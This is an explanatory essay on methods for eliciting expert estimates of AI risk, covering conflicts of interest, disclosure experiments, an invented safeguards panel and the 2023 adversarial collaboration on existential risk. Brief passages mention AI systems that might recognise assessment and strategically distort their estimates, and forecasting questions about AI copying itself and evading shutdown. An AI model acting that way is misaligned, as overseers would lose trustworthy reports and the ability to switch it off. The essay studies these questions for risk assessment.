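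### Separating advocates from evaluators

In the 1980s, two teams estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the other for the electricity industry. Their average results differed greatly. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) examined why and published guidelines in 1997. It attributed the gap more to differences in procedure than in science. In the regulator's study, a single expert's model of ground shaking had greatly raised the average hazard estimate.

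The SSHAC guidelines give experts different jobs. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, often his or her own. A *resource expert* supplies data without arguing for a conclusion. *Evaluators* question both, consider the alternatives, and assign probabilities that represent the range of views an informed scientific community would hold. In the most elaborate studies, a separate panel reviews the work while it is under way, so it can object before the results are final.

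Separating proponents from evaluators guards against motivated answers by having experts with a stake supply arguments and evidence, which others can check, while evaluators supply the estimate, which others mostly can't check. Under such a procedure, an engineer at an AI developer could explain why its safeguards work and take questions from people who had broken them, but she wouldn't set the parameter herself.

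An expert with a stake in the result could still influence it. Evaluators who know less than she does may not notice a missing test. She could also persuade them to include an optimistic model as one respectable view among several, which would lower the average estimate even if they gave the model little weight. The evaluators need to be impartial too, and in a small field some of them will have promoted models of their own. SSHAC expects them to put their advocacy aside, but nobody can observe whether they do. Strong earthquakes are so rare at any one site that the SSHAC guidelines, like NUREG-1150, have little record of accuracy to support them.

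### Asking what an impartial observer would believe

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, produces an agreed distribution instead of an average. Experts read a shared summary of the evidence and privately write down their own judgements. The facilitator reveals these, and the group discusses why they differ. The facilitator then asks what a *rational impartial observer* would believe after hearing the discussion.

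Asking what an impartial listener would estimate lets an employee depart from her own figure without admitting that she was wrong. She can keep her estimate of 0.15 and accept that an impartial listener who had heard about the successful attacks would say 0.25. This may help a public sceptic or a campaigner even more, because they often have a stake in staying consistent with what they have said before. SHELF's record forms also include declarations of interest.

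But the panel members decide what the imaginary observer thinks, so if most of them share a stake, the observer will probably share it too. A confident speaker can also wear down the others, and the need for agreement gives some bargaining power to anyone who refuses to compromise. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop said relying on consensus had exposed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk.

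### Earning weight on test questions

Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts by how well they do on *calibration questions*, which come from their own field and have answers the organiser already knows. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, and a high value that she thinks it has a 5 percent chance of falling above. If her ranges are right, out of 20 answers about one should fall below her low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value.

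Suppose the actual counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Cooke's score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The calculation compares the observed shares *s* with the expected shares *p* through

2N Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of questions. Here it gives 40 × 0.311 = 12.4, and a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom exceeds that value about 0.6 percent of the time. The expert's ranges are therefore too narrow. The organiser usually gives no weight to experts who score below a cutoff, and weights the others by their calibration score multiplied by a measure of how informative their ranges are.

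Cooke and his colleagues have tested the method by weighting experts by their scores on some calibration questions, then predicting the answers to others. The weighted combination was usually more accurate than a simple average. This is the best evidence for these protocols because it compares estimates with true answers, but the experts typically had nothing to gain from how they answered. An employee can answer 20 neutral questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then skew her estimate of the one parameter that affects her company. Her weight would then give the skewed estimate more influence than it would have in a simple average.

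Organisers could make the test more relevant by using calibration questions that involve the same stake, such as how often attackers got past the safeguards of the company's earlier models. If the truth lay above an expert's median on nine of ten such questions, a result at least that lopsided in that direction would occur by chance only about one time in 93. This would show that the expert tends to guess too low but not why, since Carl, who was an optimist before he joined the developer, would produce the same pattern as Ben. The organiser would also need the company's records to know the answers, and an expert who recognised the purpose of these questions could answer them honestly too.

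### Private answers, anonymity and written reasons

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts make private estimates, hold a discussion, and then make a second round of private estimates. These are usually combined in a simple average, so the experts don't have to agree. Experts also say how confident they are in their own ranges, which helps correct overconfidence but not bias from having a stake in the answer.

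The private first answer commits each person to a view before they hear the others. The evidence for this step comes partly from research on idea generation, where people who work alone first produce more varied and better ideas than groups that brainstorm together. The private second answer matters more when experts have a stake in the result, because it lets them change their minds without publicly backing down.

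Anonymity removes one of Ana's reasons to shade her estimate, but she still owns her shares. It also removes accountability, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend "adequate levels of accountability" for experts who favour a particular choice. An organiser can partly solve this by recording who gave each answer and why, then showing the panel the written reasons without names. A reason that mentions unpublished tests would still identify the employee.

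A facilitator who has no stake in the answer can ask each expert for missing evidence and stop one person from dominating. But facilitators can also introduce bias by choosing which disagreements to discuss, so a developer that runs its own panel can influence the result even if it contributes no estimates.

The table shows which protocols rely most on each safeguard. Several of them share steps.

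| Safeguard | Main protocols | Mainly addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening talk about motives | Stanford | Stakes | No direct test |
| Experts who disagree | NUREG-1150, SSHAC | Stakes and shared errors | Better received by reviewers |
| Separate advocates and evaluators | SSHAC | Stakes | No check against outcomes |
| Impartial-observer question | SHELF | Stakes, group disagreement | No direct test |
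| Private first estimate | NUREG-1150, SHELF, IDEA | Anchoring on others, social pressure | Studies of how groups generate ideas |
| Hypothetical bets | Stanford | Careless or wishful answers | Untested against motives |
| Weights from test questions | Cooke | Overconfidence | Tested on known answers, usually without a stake |
| Arguing against one's own answer | Stanford | Anchoring, one-sided recall | Experiments on anchoring and a lawsuit |

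The most relevant evidence comes from the lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues. Students with a stake in the outcome gave much less one-sided estimates after listing the weaknesses in their own case, though they were probably sincere to begin with.

### A session at the safeguards node

Suppose that Ben, who works for the developer, joins five outsiders to estimate the safeguards node, whose true value is 0.3. The developer has published two rounds of tests, in which 5 of 40 people and then 6 of 40 got useful help from the model, a combined rate of about 0.14. In a third, unpublished round, 25 of 40 did. Ben discounts that round because the testers worked in teams. Over all three rounds, the rate is 36 in 120, or 0.3. This session is invented, including how people respond.

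The facilitator, who has no connection to the company, first asks Ben privately how a high estimate would hurt him. He says that his project would slip and his shares might fall. She tells him that nobody will treat his number as a promise about the product, and that the company will not see it. They agree to count an attacker as successful if the model supplies a working step that the attacker could not have completed alone.

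She then asks how likely it is that the true value exceeds 0.1, and how likely that it exceeds 0.2. Abbas and colleagues, among others, found that people are less overconfident when they are given values and asked for probabilities than when they are given probabilities and asked for values. Ben answers 80 and 25 percent, which puts his median at about 0.15. She offers him an imaginary prize for betting correctly on whether the true value is above or below 0.15. He would rather bet on "above", so he raises his median to 0.18.

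The outsiders have seen only the published tests. Their first estimates are 0.1, 0.15, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.2, so the panel's average is 0.163. With the other three parameters unchanged, the risk model would give 0.016 events a year, and the regulator would allow the release.

Next, the facilitator asks everyone to write the strongest case against their own figure. Ben has to explain how the true value could be above 0.3, and the only good argument he can find is the third round. With the company's permission, he describes it to the panel. One of the outsiders points out that criminals work in teams too. In the second private round of estimates, the outsiders answer 0.25, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.35, and Ben answers 0.22. The average is 0.287, the model's result is 0.029, and the regulator refuses the release.

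Ben's estimate rose only from 0.15 to 0.22, which accounts for about a tenth of the increase in the panel's average since he first answered. Most of the increase came from the outsiders, who now had the evidence he had been discounting.

If Ana had been in his place, she would not have mentioned the third round. Her real estimate is 0.3, but she would have answered 0.15 throughout and placed her imaginary bets to match. The panel's average would have stayed near 0.16, and nothing in the session would have exposed her. A better defence would be to ask her for a complete list of the tests the company had run on these safeguards. An auditor with access to the records could discover that she had left out a test, whereas nobody could show that her answer of 0.15 was dishonest.

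### How the 2025 AI cyber risk study did it

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had a track record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine agreed to join the panel. The researchers call this a convenience sample, meaning they took whoever was available. Experts who agree to weeks of work on AI-assisted attacks may worry more about the subject than those who decline, though some may just have had more time.

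The human panel estimated one of the nine risk models, the one on ransomware attacks on small companies. With ten parameters and five levels of AI ability for each, a full set was 50 estimates per round. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about parameters whose value without AI was already at least 85 percent.

The report's 20 authors list twelve affiliations, including SaferAI, RAND, Harvard Kennedy School, the Alan Turing Institute and Cisco. None is a leading AI developer, but some have an interest in the subject, since Cisco sells security products and another affiliation, Irregular, tests AI models for their developers. The authors' affiliations don't show where the nine panel members worked.

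In their companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that expert judgements can reflect "personal biases". They try to limit these by combining several experts' judgements and following IDEA. Besides IDEA's usual steps, they used simple calibration exercises and had superforecasters run the discussion and question the experts' reasoning. The superforecasters had no obvious stake in the answers, but they would find it hard to notice that a specialist had left out a technical result. The paper describes no step for asking experts what they stand to gain or lose, and neither its main text nor its acknowledgements contain a conflict-of-interest statement.

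One small test came close to checking whether a reviewer can spot manipulated estimates. Before sending twelve probabilities to an expert reviewer, the researchers falsified three of them, along with the reasons given. The reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and an expert trying to avoid notice would change a number much less than researchers testing a reviewer would.

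The researchers also compared the distance of each expert's best guess from the group average with the width of the expert's range. Someone who disagrees with everyone else should usually be less certain. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. An organiser could ask a confident outlier for more evidence, but the expert might have a stake in the answer, private knowledge or too much self-confidence. One panel member gave a figure three times lower than the value without any AI, and another gave identical estimates for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues suggest that the first had overlooked the information provided, which is a more ordinary explanation than a motive.

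The way they combined the answers also affects how much an expert's stake can change the result. In each simulation they drew every parameter from a single expert, chosen at random, so an expert's tendency to answer high or low carries through the whole chain. Suppose that in the invented example, eight of nine experts give numbers that produce 0.03 events a year. If the ninth doubles all four numbers, that expert's result is 0.48 and the panel's mean rises to 0.08. If the ninth halves them all, the mean falls only to 0.027. As with a single parameter, one expert who answers high moves the mean far more than one who answers low. In the actual study, the mean of the human panel's results was above the middle half of the distribution, so a minority of high values pulled it up. Those values could have come from one or two experts or from wide ranges across the panel.

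For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Simulated specialists have no salary or shares, but Anthropic, which made the language model, has a large stake in how dangerous people believe AI to be. On the ransomware model, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, and their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. In an earlier comparison with two groups of human experts, simulated estimates agreed closely with only one group's.

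Simulated experts also got less scrutiny from each other, because the researchers used only one round after finding that a second did not significantly improve the estimates. A single human expert checked the results for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when people are assessing them and could then strategically distort their estimates. None of the protocols above has a step to guard against that.

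## Do disclosing and excluding conflicted experts work?

An organiser who learns that an expert has a stake can limit the expert's role. From least to most restrictive, the options are to have the expert declare the stake and take part as usual, skip the questions it affects, give evidence without making estimates, or stay off the panel.

In the invented session, the choice could have changed the result at the safeguards node, where the true value was 0.3. Ben took part fully and told the outsiders about the unpublished tests, and the panel's average was 0.287. If he had given the same evidence but no estimate, the five outsiders would have averaged 0.30. If the organiser had excluded him, or sent him out of the room for that question, the outsiders would have stayed at 0.16, and the regulator would have allowed the release. Excluding Ana, who would have kept quiet about the tests, would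 have changed almost nothing.

### What advisers did after declaring a stake

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Disclosure protects people only if they discount the advice by about the right amount and the adviser doesn't respond by distorting it further.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with 147 students. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned up to $5 for accuracy, but saw each jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other two groups earned up to $5.50 when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of those groups a note in large bold type under the advice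 disclosed this incentive to the estimator. Advisers also recorded private estimates, with a bonus for accuracy.

| How advisers earned money | Average advice | Advice minus private estimate | Estimators' average answer | Estimators' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | $16.48 | $0.82 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High answers, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High answers, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

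Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who saw the disclosure note discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who did not, but the advice had risen by $4. Neither the extra discounting nor the rise in the estimators' answers was statistically significant, but the increase in their average error was.

The jars were a slightly odd test because the students tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice often pushed estimates towards the truth. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because very high and very low estimates cancelled out.

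Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses near the university. It involved 261 people, and each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 when nobody disclosed this and $255,000 when they had to write the disclosure out by hand. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, but Cain reports similar effects on earnings.

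Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations for why disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or they may feel free to mislead someone they have warned. The first could easily happen on an AI risk panel. If an employee wants the organiser to use 0.15 and expects him to raise her estimate by half because she owns company shares, she will report 0.1.

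### When disclosure helps

Advisers in these experiments could not refuse the stake. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) compared that situation with one in which advisers could. Advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled, while the people they advised saw only nine of the dots. When advisers could not avoid profiting from high answers, disclosure again made their advice worse, increasing the average overestimate from 29 dots to 92.

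In the next experiment, advisers could refuse the conflicted payment and be paid for accuracy instead. About 63 percent accepted the conflicted payment when nobody would know, but only 33 percent did when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8 dots too high. Those who refused earned less on average than those who accepted, and most gave ethical reasons for refusing. A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, found the same pattern, with acceptance falling from 39 to 16 percent.

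An organiser could announce the disclosure rules months before choosing a panel, so that experts have time to avoid or drop some conflicts. A consultant who knows that the report will list her clients might turn down a developer's fee. A developer's employee would still have her salary, but she might sell her shares.

The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to look after themselves. Disclosure also improved advice in a laboratory market where investors could pay to have advisers punished. On a risk panel, though, someone would have to detect a distorted estimate before the expert could be punished for it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest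 Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying.

Disclosure can increase an adviser's influence. Sah's review *The paradox of disclosure* (2023) describes a study in which about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon describe two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon added that he was biased towards surgery because he was a surgeon, 74 percent chose surgery, compared with 65 percent otherwise, apparently because the remark made him sound more expert. Similarly, an engineer who discloses that she built an AI system's safeguards reveals both a conflict of interest and relevant expertise.

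People may also feel awkward about rejecting advice from someone who has just admitted a stake. In another experiment in Sah's review, 84 percent of people followed plainly bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, and 52 percent did when a third party disclosed it. The organiser, rather than each expert, should therefore circulate the declarations, and panel members should make their final estimates in private. Taha and Petrocelli found in *Disclosures About Disclosures* that people discounted advice more when they learned that the law required the disclosure, so the organiser should add that everyone had to complete the form.

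Sah recommends disclosing conflicts of interest before people receive advice, but this alone may not change their judgement. She and her colleagues ran a trial with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, some of whom received a letter about their doctor's industry payments before the appointment. Afterwards, 57 percent of those sent the letter knew about the payments, but the group trusted their doctors no less than other patients did. Patients may have wanted to keep trusting a doctor they could not easily replace. A panel that depends on one insider for its knowledge of the safeguards would be in a similar position.

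### How scientific agencies use the other options

Scientific agencies usually do more than require disclosure. The National Academies' policy mainly covers current interests, and the Academies must publicly disclose any conflict they accept. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food additives and pesticides for the EU, adopted stricter limits in 2017. It bars people who have investments in affected companies, generally requires a two-year gap after working for one, and limits private funding to a quarter of an expert's research budget. Industry scientists can still appear as "hearing experts", who answer questions but do not draft or vote on the conclusions.

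The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, asks experts about their employment and research funding over the previous four years. It can admit those with conflicts as "invited specialists", who join the discussion but do not write about the cancer data or take part in the final classification. The role is not limited to people from industry. One invited specialist at the 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate received a part-time salary from an environmental campaign group.

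Suppose an engineer left an AI developer three years ago and has sold her shares. She would have no current interest to report to the National Academies and would be past EFSA's two-year cooling-off period, but she would still have to declare her old job to IARC.

Exclusion can also skew a panel. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists from its advisory committees if they held its research grants, arguing that the money compromised their independence. The rule removed academics but not scientists employed by industry, and the agency abandoned it in 2020 after losing in court. An AI risk panel would be open to the opposite objection if it excluded developers' staff but kept people whose salaries depend on grants for preventing catastrophe.

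There is little direct evidence on how much knowledge a panel loses by excluding people, but the glyphosate case suggests that losing a company's evidence matters more than losing its scientists. In 2015 IARC called glyphosate probably carcinogenic, while EFSA called it unlikely to cause cancer. IARC used only public studies, whereas EFSA also used unpublished company studies. IARC also considered commercial weedkillers that contain other ingredients, so the choice of studies wasn't the only difference. Still, an AI risk panel that excluded a developer's staff without obtaining the developer's test results would similarly be estimating from different evidence than a panel that had them.

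### What AI risk studies disclose

In their survey of 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues declare no competing interests for the five core researchers, but say some panel members "may hold positions" in organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They add that nobody with a competing interest helped design the study or analyse the results. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design, but did not influence how the data were collected or interpreted. Readers can therefore judge the organisers' interests fairly well, but they can't see how panel members' stakes relate to their answers.

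Murray and colleagues included no such statement in their methods paper. The omission is weak evidence about the quality of their estimates, but it leaves readers with less information for detecting bias.

The best-known dispute over disclosure in AI concerned FrontierMath, a test made up of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI revealed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

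A contractor then complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the people who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post referred to more than 60 mathematicians. Their confidentiality agreements covered only the problems, and most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

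Epoch AI reported in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions, except those for a 50-problem set that Epoch AI was still completing. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions, but readers need to know about it when judging o3's score.

Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI said in a statement that it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and had asked for it before the November announcement. But the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so it does not explain why they didn't know.

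Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both. Its *Funders* page now lists its work for AI companies by year, including an audit of the FrontierMath data for OpenAI in 2026, and discloses that Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. The list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, and it gives no amounts for the company work, though it does for most donations. The page is still much more informative than what risk studies usually publish about their panels.

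### What a usable declaration would contain

A declaration for an AI risk panel should ask experts for facts rather than whether they think they are biased, because people tend to believe they are immune to bias. The financial section should cover employers, clients, grants and fees over the past four years, jobs the expert is seeking, and shares or options, with their approximate value and vesting dates. An evaluator should also declare whether her work depends on a developer's permission to use its models.

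The form should ask about advocacy in the same detail, including campaign groups the expert has led, joined or funded, public letters signed, and lawsuits or bills supported. Experts should also list any probabilities they have published, with dates, and their best-known public statements about AI risk. The dates would show whether an expert held a view before taking the job, and the statements would help the organiser choose experts who disagree with one another.

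Finally, experts should state which nodes their stakes affect and which answers would benefit them. A campaigner might write: "I have run a group that supports licensing AI developers since 2022, and two donors provide most of its income. In 2023 I put the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at 20 percent. I own no shares in AI companies. A high value at the severity node would help our campaign." Ben might write: "I work on the safeguards and hold shares that vest next year. A low value at the safeguards node would help me. I have seen unpublished test results and need my employer's permission to describe them." The organiser could then let the campaigner estimate the safeguards node and question her as a witness on severity, and do the reverse with Ben. The panel would also learn from Ben's disclosure that unpublished test results exist before anyone made an estimate.

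Some experts will be unable to complete a disclosure form. OpenAI's old exit agreement barred people from acknowledging that it existed, so a former employee could not have declared the agreement without breaking it. The form should therefore include the answer "I cannot say", and the organiser should report how many people chose it. In Sah and Loewenstein's third experiment, people rated the trustworthiness of advice at 2.6 out of 5 when they learned that the adviser had chosen not to disclose, compared with 3.8 when the adviser did disclose. That reaction is reasonable when an adviser chooses not to disclose, but unfair when a contract forbids it.

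Publishing the declarations can also undermine the anonymity that helps people answer candidly. Suppose the organiser names the panel members and their stakes, then reports the average with and without developers' staff. In Ben's session, the average is 0.287 for all six people and 0.30 for the five who don't work for developers, so anyone can calculate that Ben answered about 0.22 (6 × 0.287 − 5 × 0.30). When a group has only one or two people, the organiser could instead report whether leaving them out moves the result across the regulator's limit. In Ben's session it would not, since the estimated risk is about 0.03 events a year either way.

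## What happens when AI risk optimists and pessimists work together?

An organiser can use declarations of interest to judge which way each expert's stakes are likely to push an estimate, but not whose estimate is better. Another option is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree about a subject design and carry out a study of it together.

### The method and its record in psychology

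In the 1980s the psychologists Miriam Erez and Gary Latham got conflicting results on whether people do better when they help to set their own goals. Together they designed four experiments that explained the difference. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed a similar method about ten years later without knowing of theirs. With Barbara Mellers as arbiter, he and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed with him, tested whether the conjunction fallacy disappears when a question asks for a frequency, such as how many people out of 100, instead of a probability.

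*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the usual rules of adversarial collaboration. Each side has to show that it can describe the other's view fairly. Both then agree in advance what evidence should move each of them towards the other, and a neutral umpire often enforces the agreement. This makes motivated reasoning harder, because a rival checks the design and both sides must decide what a result would mean before they see it. Clark (2022), who promotes the method, cites studies in which scientists' prior beliefs affected how they judged their own and their peers' research.

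Adversarial collaboration seldom converts participants to the other side. "People don't change their minds," Kahneman said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 collaborations. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough.

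Isch and colleagues know of no collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat. They suggest that motivated reasoning can survive even under the rules of such collaborations. But the results were often mixed, and scholars whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer the survey. Most of the 29 respondents thought the joint work was better than their other papers, and 27 would do it again. All of them had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the survey missed people whose collaborations broke down.

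INTREPID, a recent collaboration on theories of consciousness, illustrates another difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) explains that when researchers look for a test on which every theory makes a prediction, they may end up testing something peripheral to the theories. The same could happen with AI risk, where the disagreement is about the next century but the tests have to finish in a few years.

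### The 2023 study

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI risk after the 2022 forecasting tournament, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full report in 2024, and the journal Risk Analysis published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of 11 safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10 percent.

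Both groups estimated the probability that AI causes an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

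| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 250 times the sceptics' to 167 times, and only part of that small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments or the public were responding to AI risk, and one of these three halved an estimate of 60 percent partly for that reason. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began. It is easy for a safety advocate to lower an estimate because officials have started to listen, since doing so does not involve admitting a mistake.

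### How much would an answer change someone's mind?

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Each person spent ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising ones and about an hour on each of four others, some of which were reworked versions of earlier questions. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The organisers calculated what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

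They ranked the cruxes by *value of information*, which measures how much people expect an answer to reduce their uncertainty. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 percent. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these two figures must average to her present estimate (0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × 0.157 ≈ 0.20).

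With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is now H(0.2) = 0.217. Depending on the answer, it will become H(0.28) = 0.258 or H(0.157) = 0.189, which average 0.213 when weighted by the chances of each answer. She therefore expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty by about 0.0045, or 2 percent. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it.

A score of 2 percent was good in this study. The concerned group's best question, with a median score of 2.4 percent, was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. The sceptics' best question, at 1.2 percent, was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more in 2030.

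Each group would therefore learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group's median would fall from 25 to 6 percent, but the sceptics' median would not move. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated other people's opinions as signs of what evidence would have appeared by 2030. People might also follow their peers to keep their standing, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

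Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

### The crux that would close 5 percent of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much learning the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer together. The best question by this measure was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off.

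They illustrate it with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael puts it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5 percent while Blake's will hardly change, so the gap will widen to about 30 points. If the answer is no, Yael's will fall to 19.4 percent and the gap will narrow to about 19 points.

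Blake puts the chance of a yes at 15 percent and Yael puts it at 31.5 percent. Combining their odds gives 22 percent. At that probability, the average future gap is 21.7 points, one point less than today. The reduction is 5.35 percent on the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use.

Yael herself does not expect even that much convergence. If the chance of a yes is 31.5 percent, as she estimates, the average future gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, because her possible future estimates must average out to her present one. The expected reduction comes entirely from giving weight to Blake's view that a yes is unlikely.

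This helps explain why no single question did better. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. People with very low estimates also have little room to expect a large increase. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.1 percent, for example, can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that they will later put it at 1 percent or more.

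### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about a set of bad outcomes from AI, including human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
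| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The figures for each period don't add up exactly to the totals because each is a separate median. The sceptics expected roughly as much trouble as the concerned group, but much later. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to improve more slowly than software, and companies or governments to hold back some powerful systems.

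Part of the agreement comes from adding up different kinds of harm, so people who agree on the probability of a bad outcome may have very different outcomes in mind. The concerned group put the chance that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 at 12 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.02 percent. The sceptics gave a higher probability to a large fall in wellbeing caused by human misuse of AI, 4 percent compared with the concerned group's 2 percent.

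### Why didn't they converge?

Critics of the 2022 tournament thought the two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. That explanation fits the 2023 study less well, because participants worked for 25 to 100 hours and afterwards each group could summarise most of the other's main points.

A reader who commented on the institute's post pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptical group, while one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

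Judging by the cruxes, different expectations about the next few years explain little of the gap between optimists and pessimists. Resolving even the best crux would close only about 5 percent of it, although the organisers did not ask what would happen if several surprising events occurred together.

The omitted argument points to a deeper disagreement about which outcome needs explaining. Sceptics tended to treat extinction as the end of a long chain of events, each of which might not happen, while concerned participants tended to treat survival that way. Suppose the chain has five steps, each with a probability of one half. Multiplying them gives about 3 percent, which is the probability of extinction in the sceptics' model and of survival in the concerned participants' model. Both groups could estimate every parameter carefully and still get opposite results, because they had built different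 models.

Sceptics also put more trust in how often similar things had happened before, while concerned participants put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Some readers doubted that this was a general difference in outlook. One suggested that the concerned group might use such arguments only for AI, which would be special pleading. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever reasoning they normally prefer.

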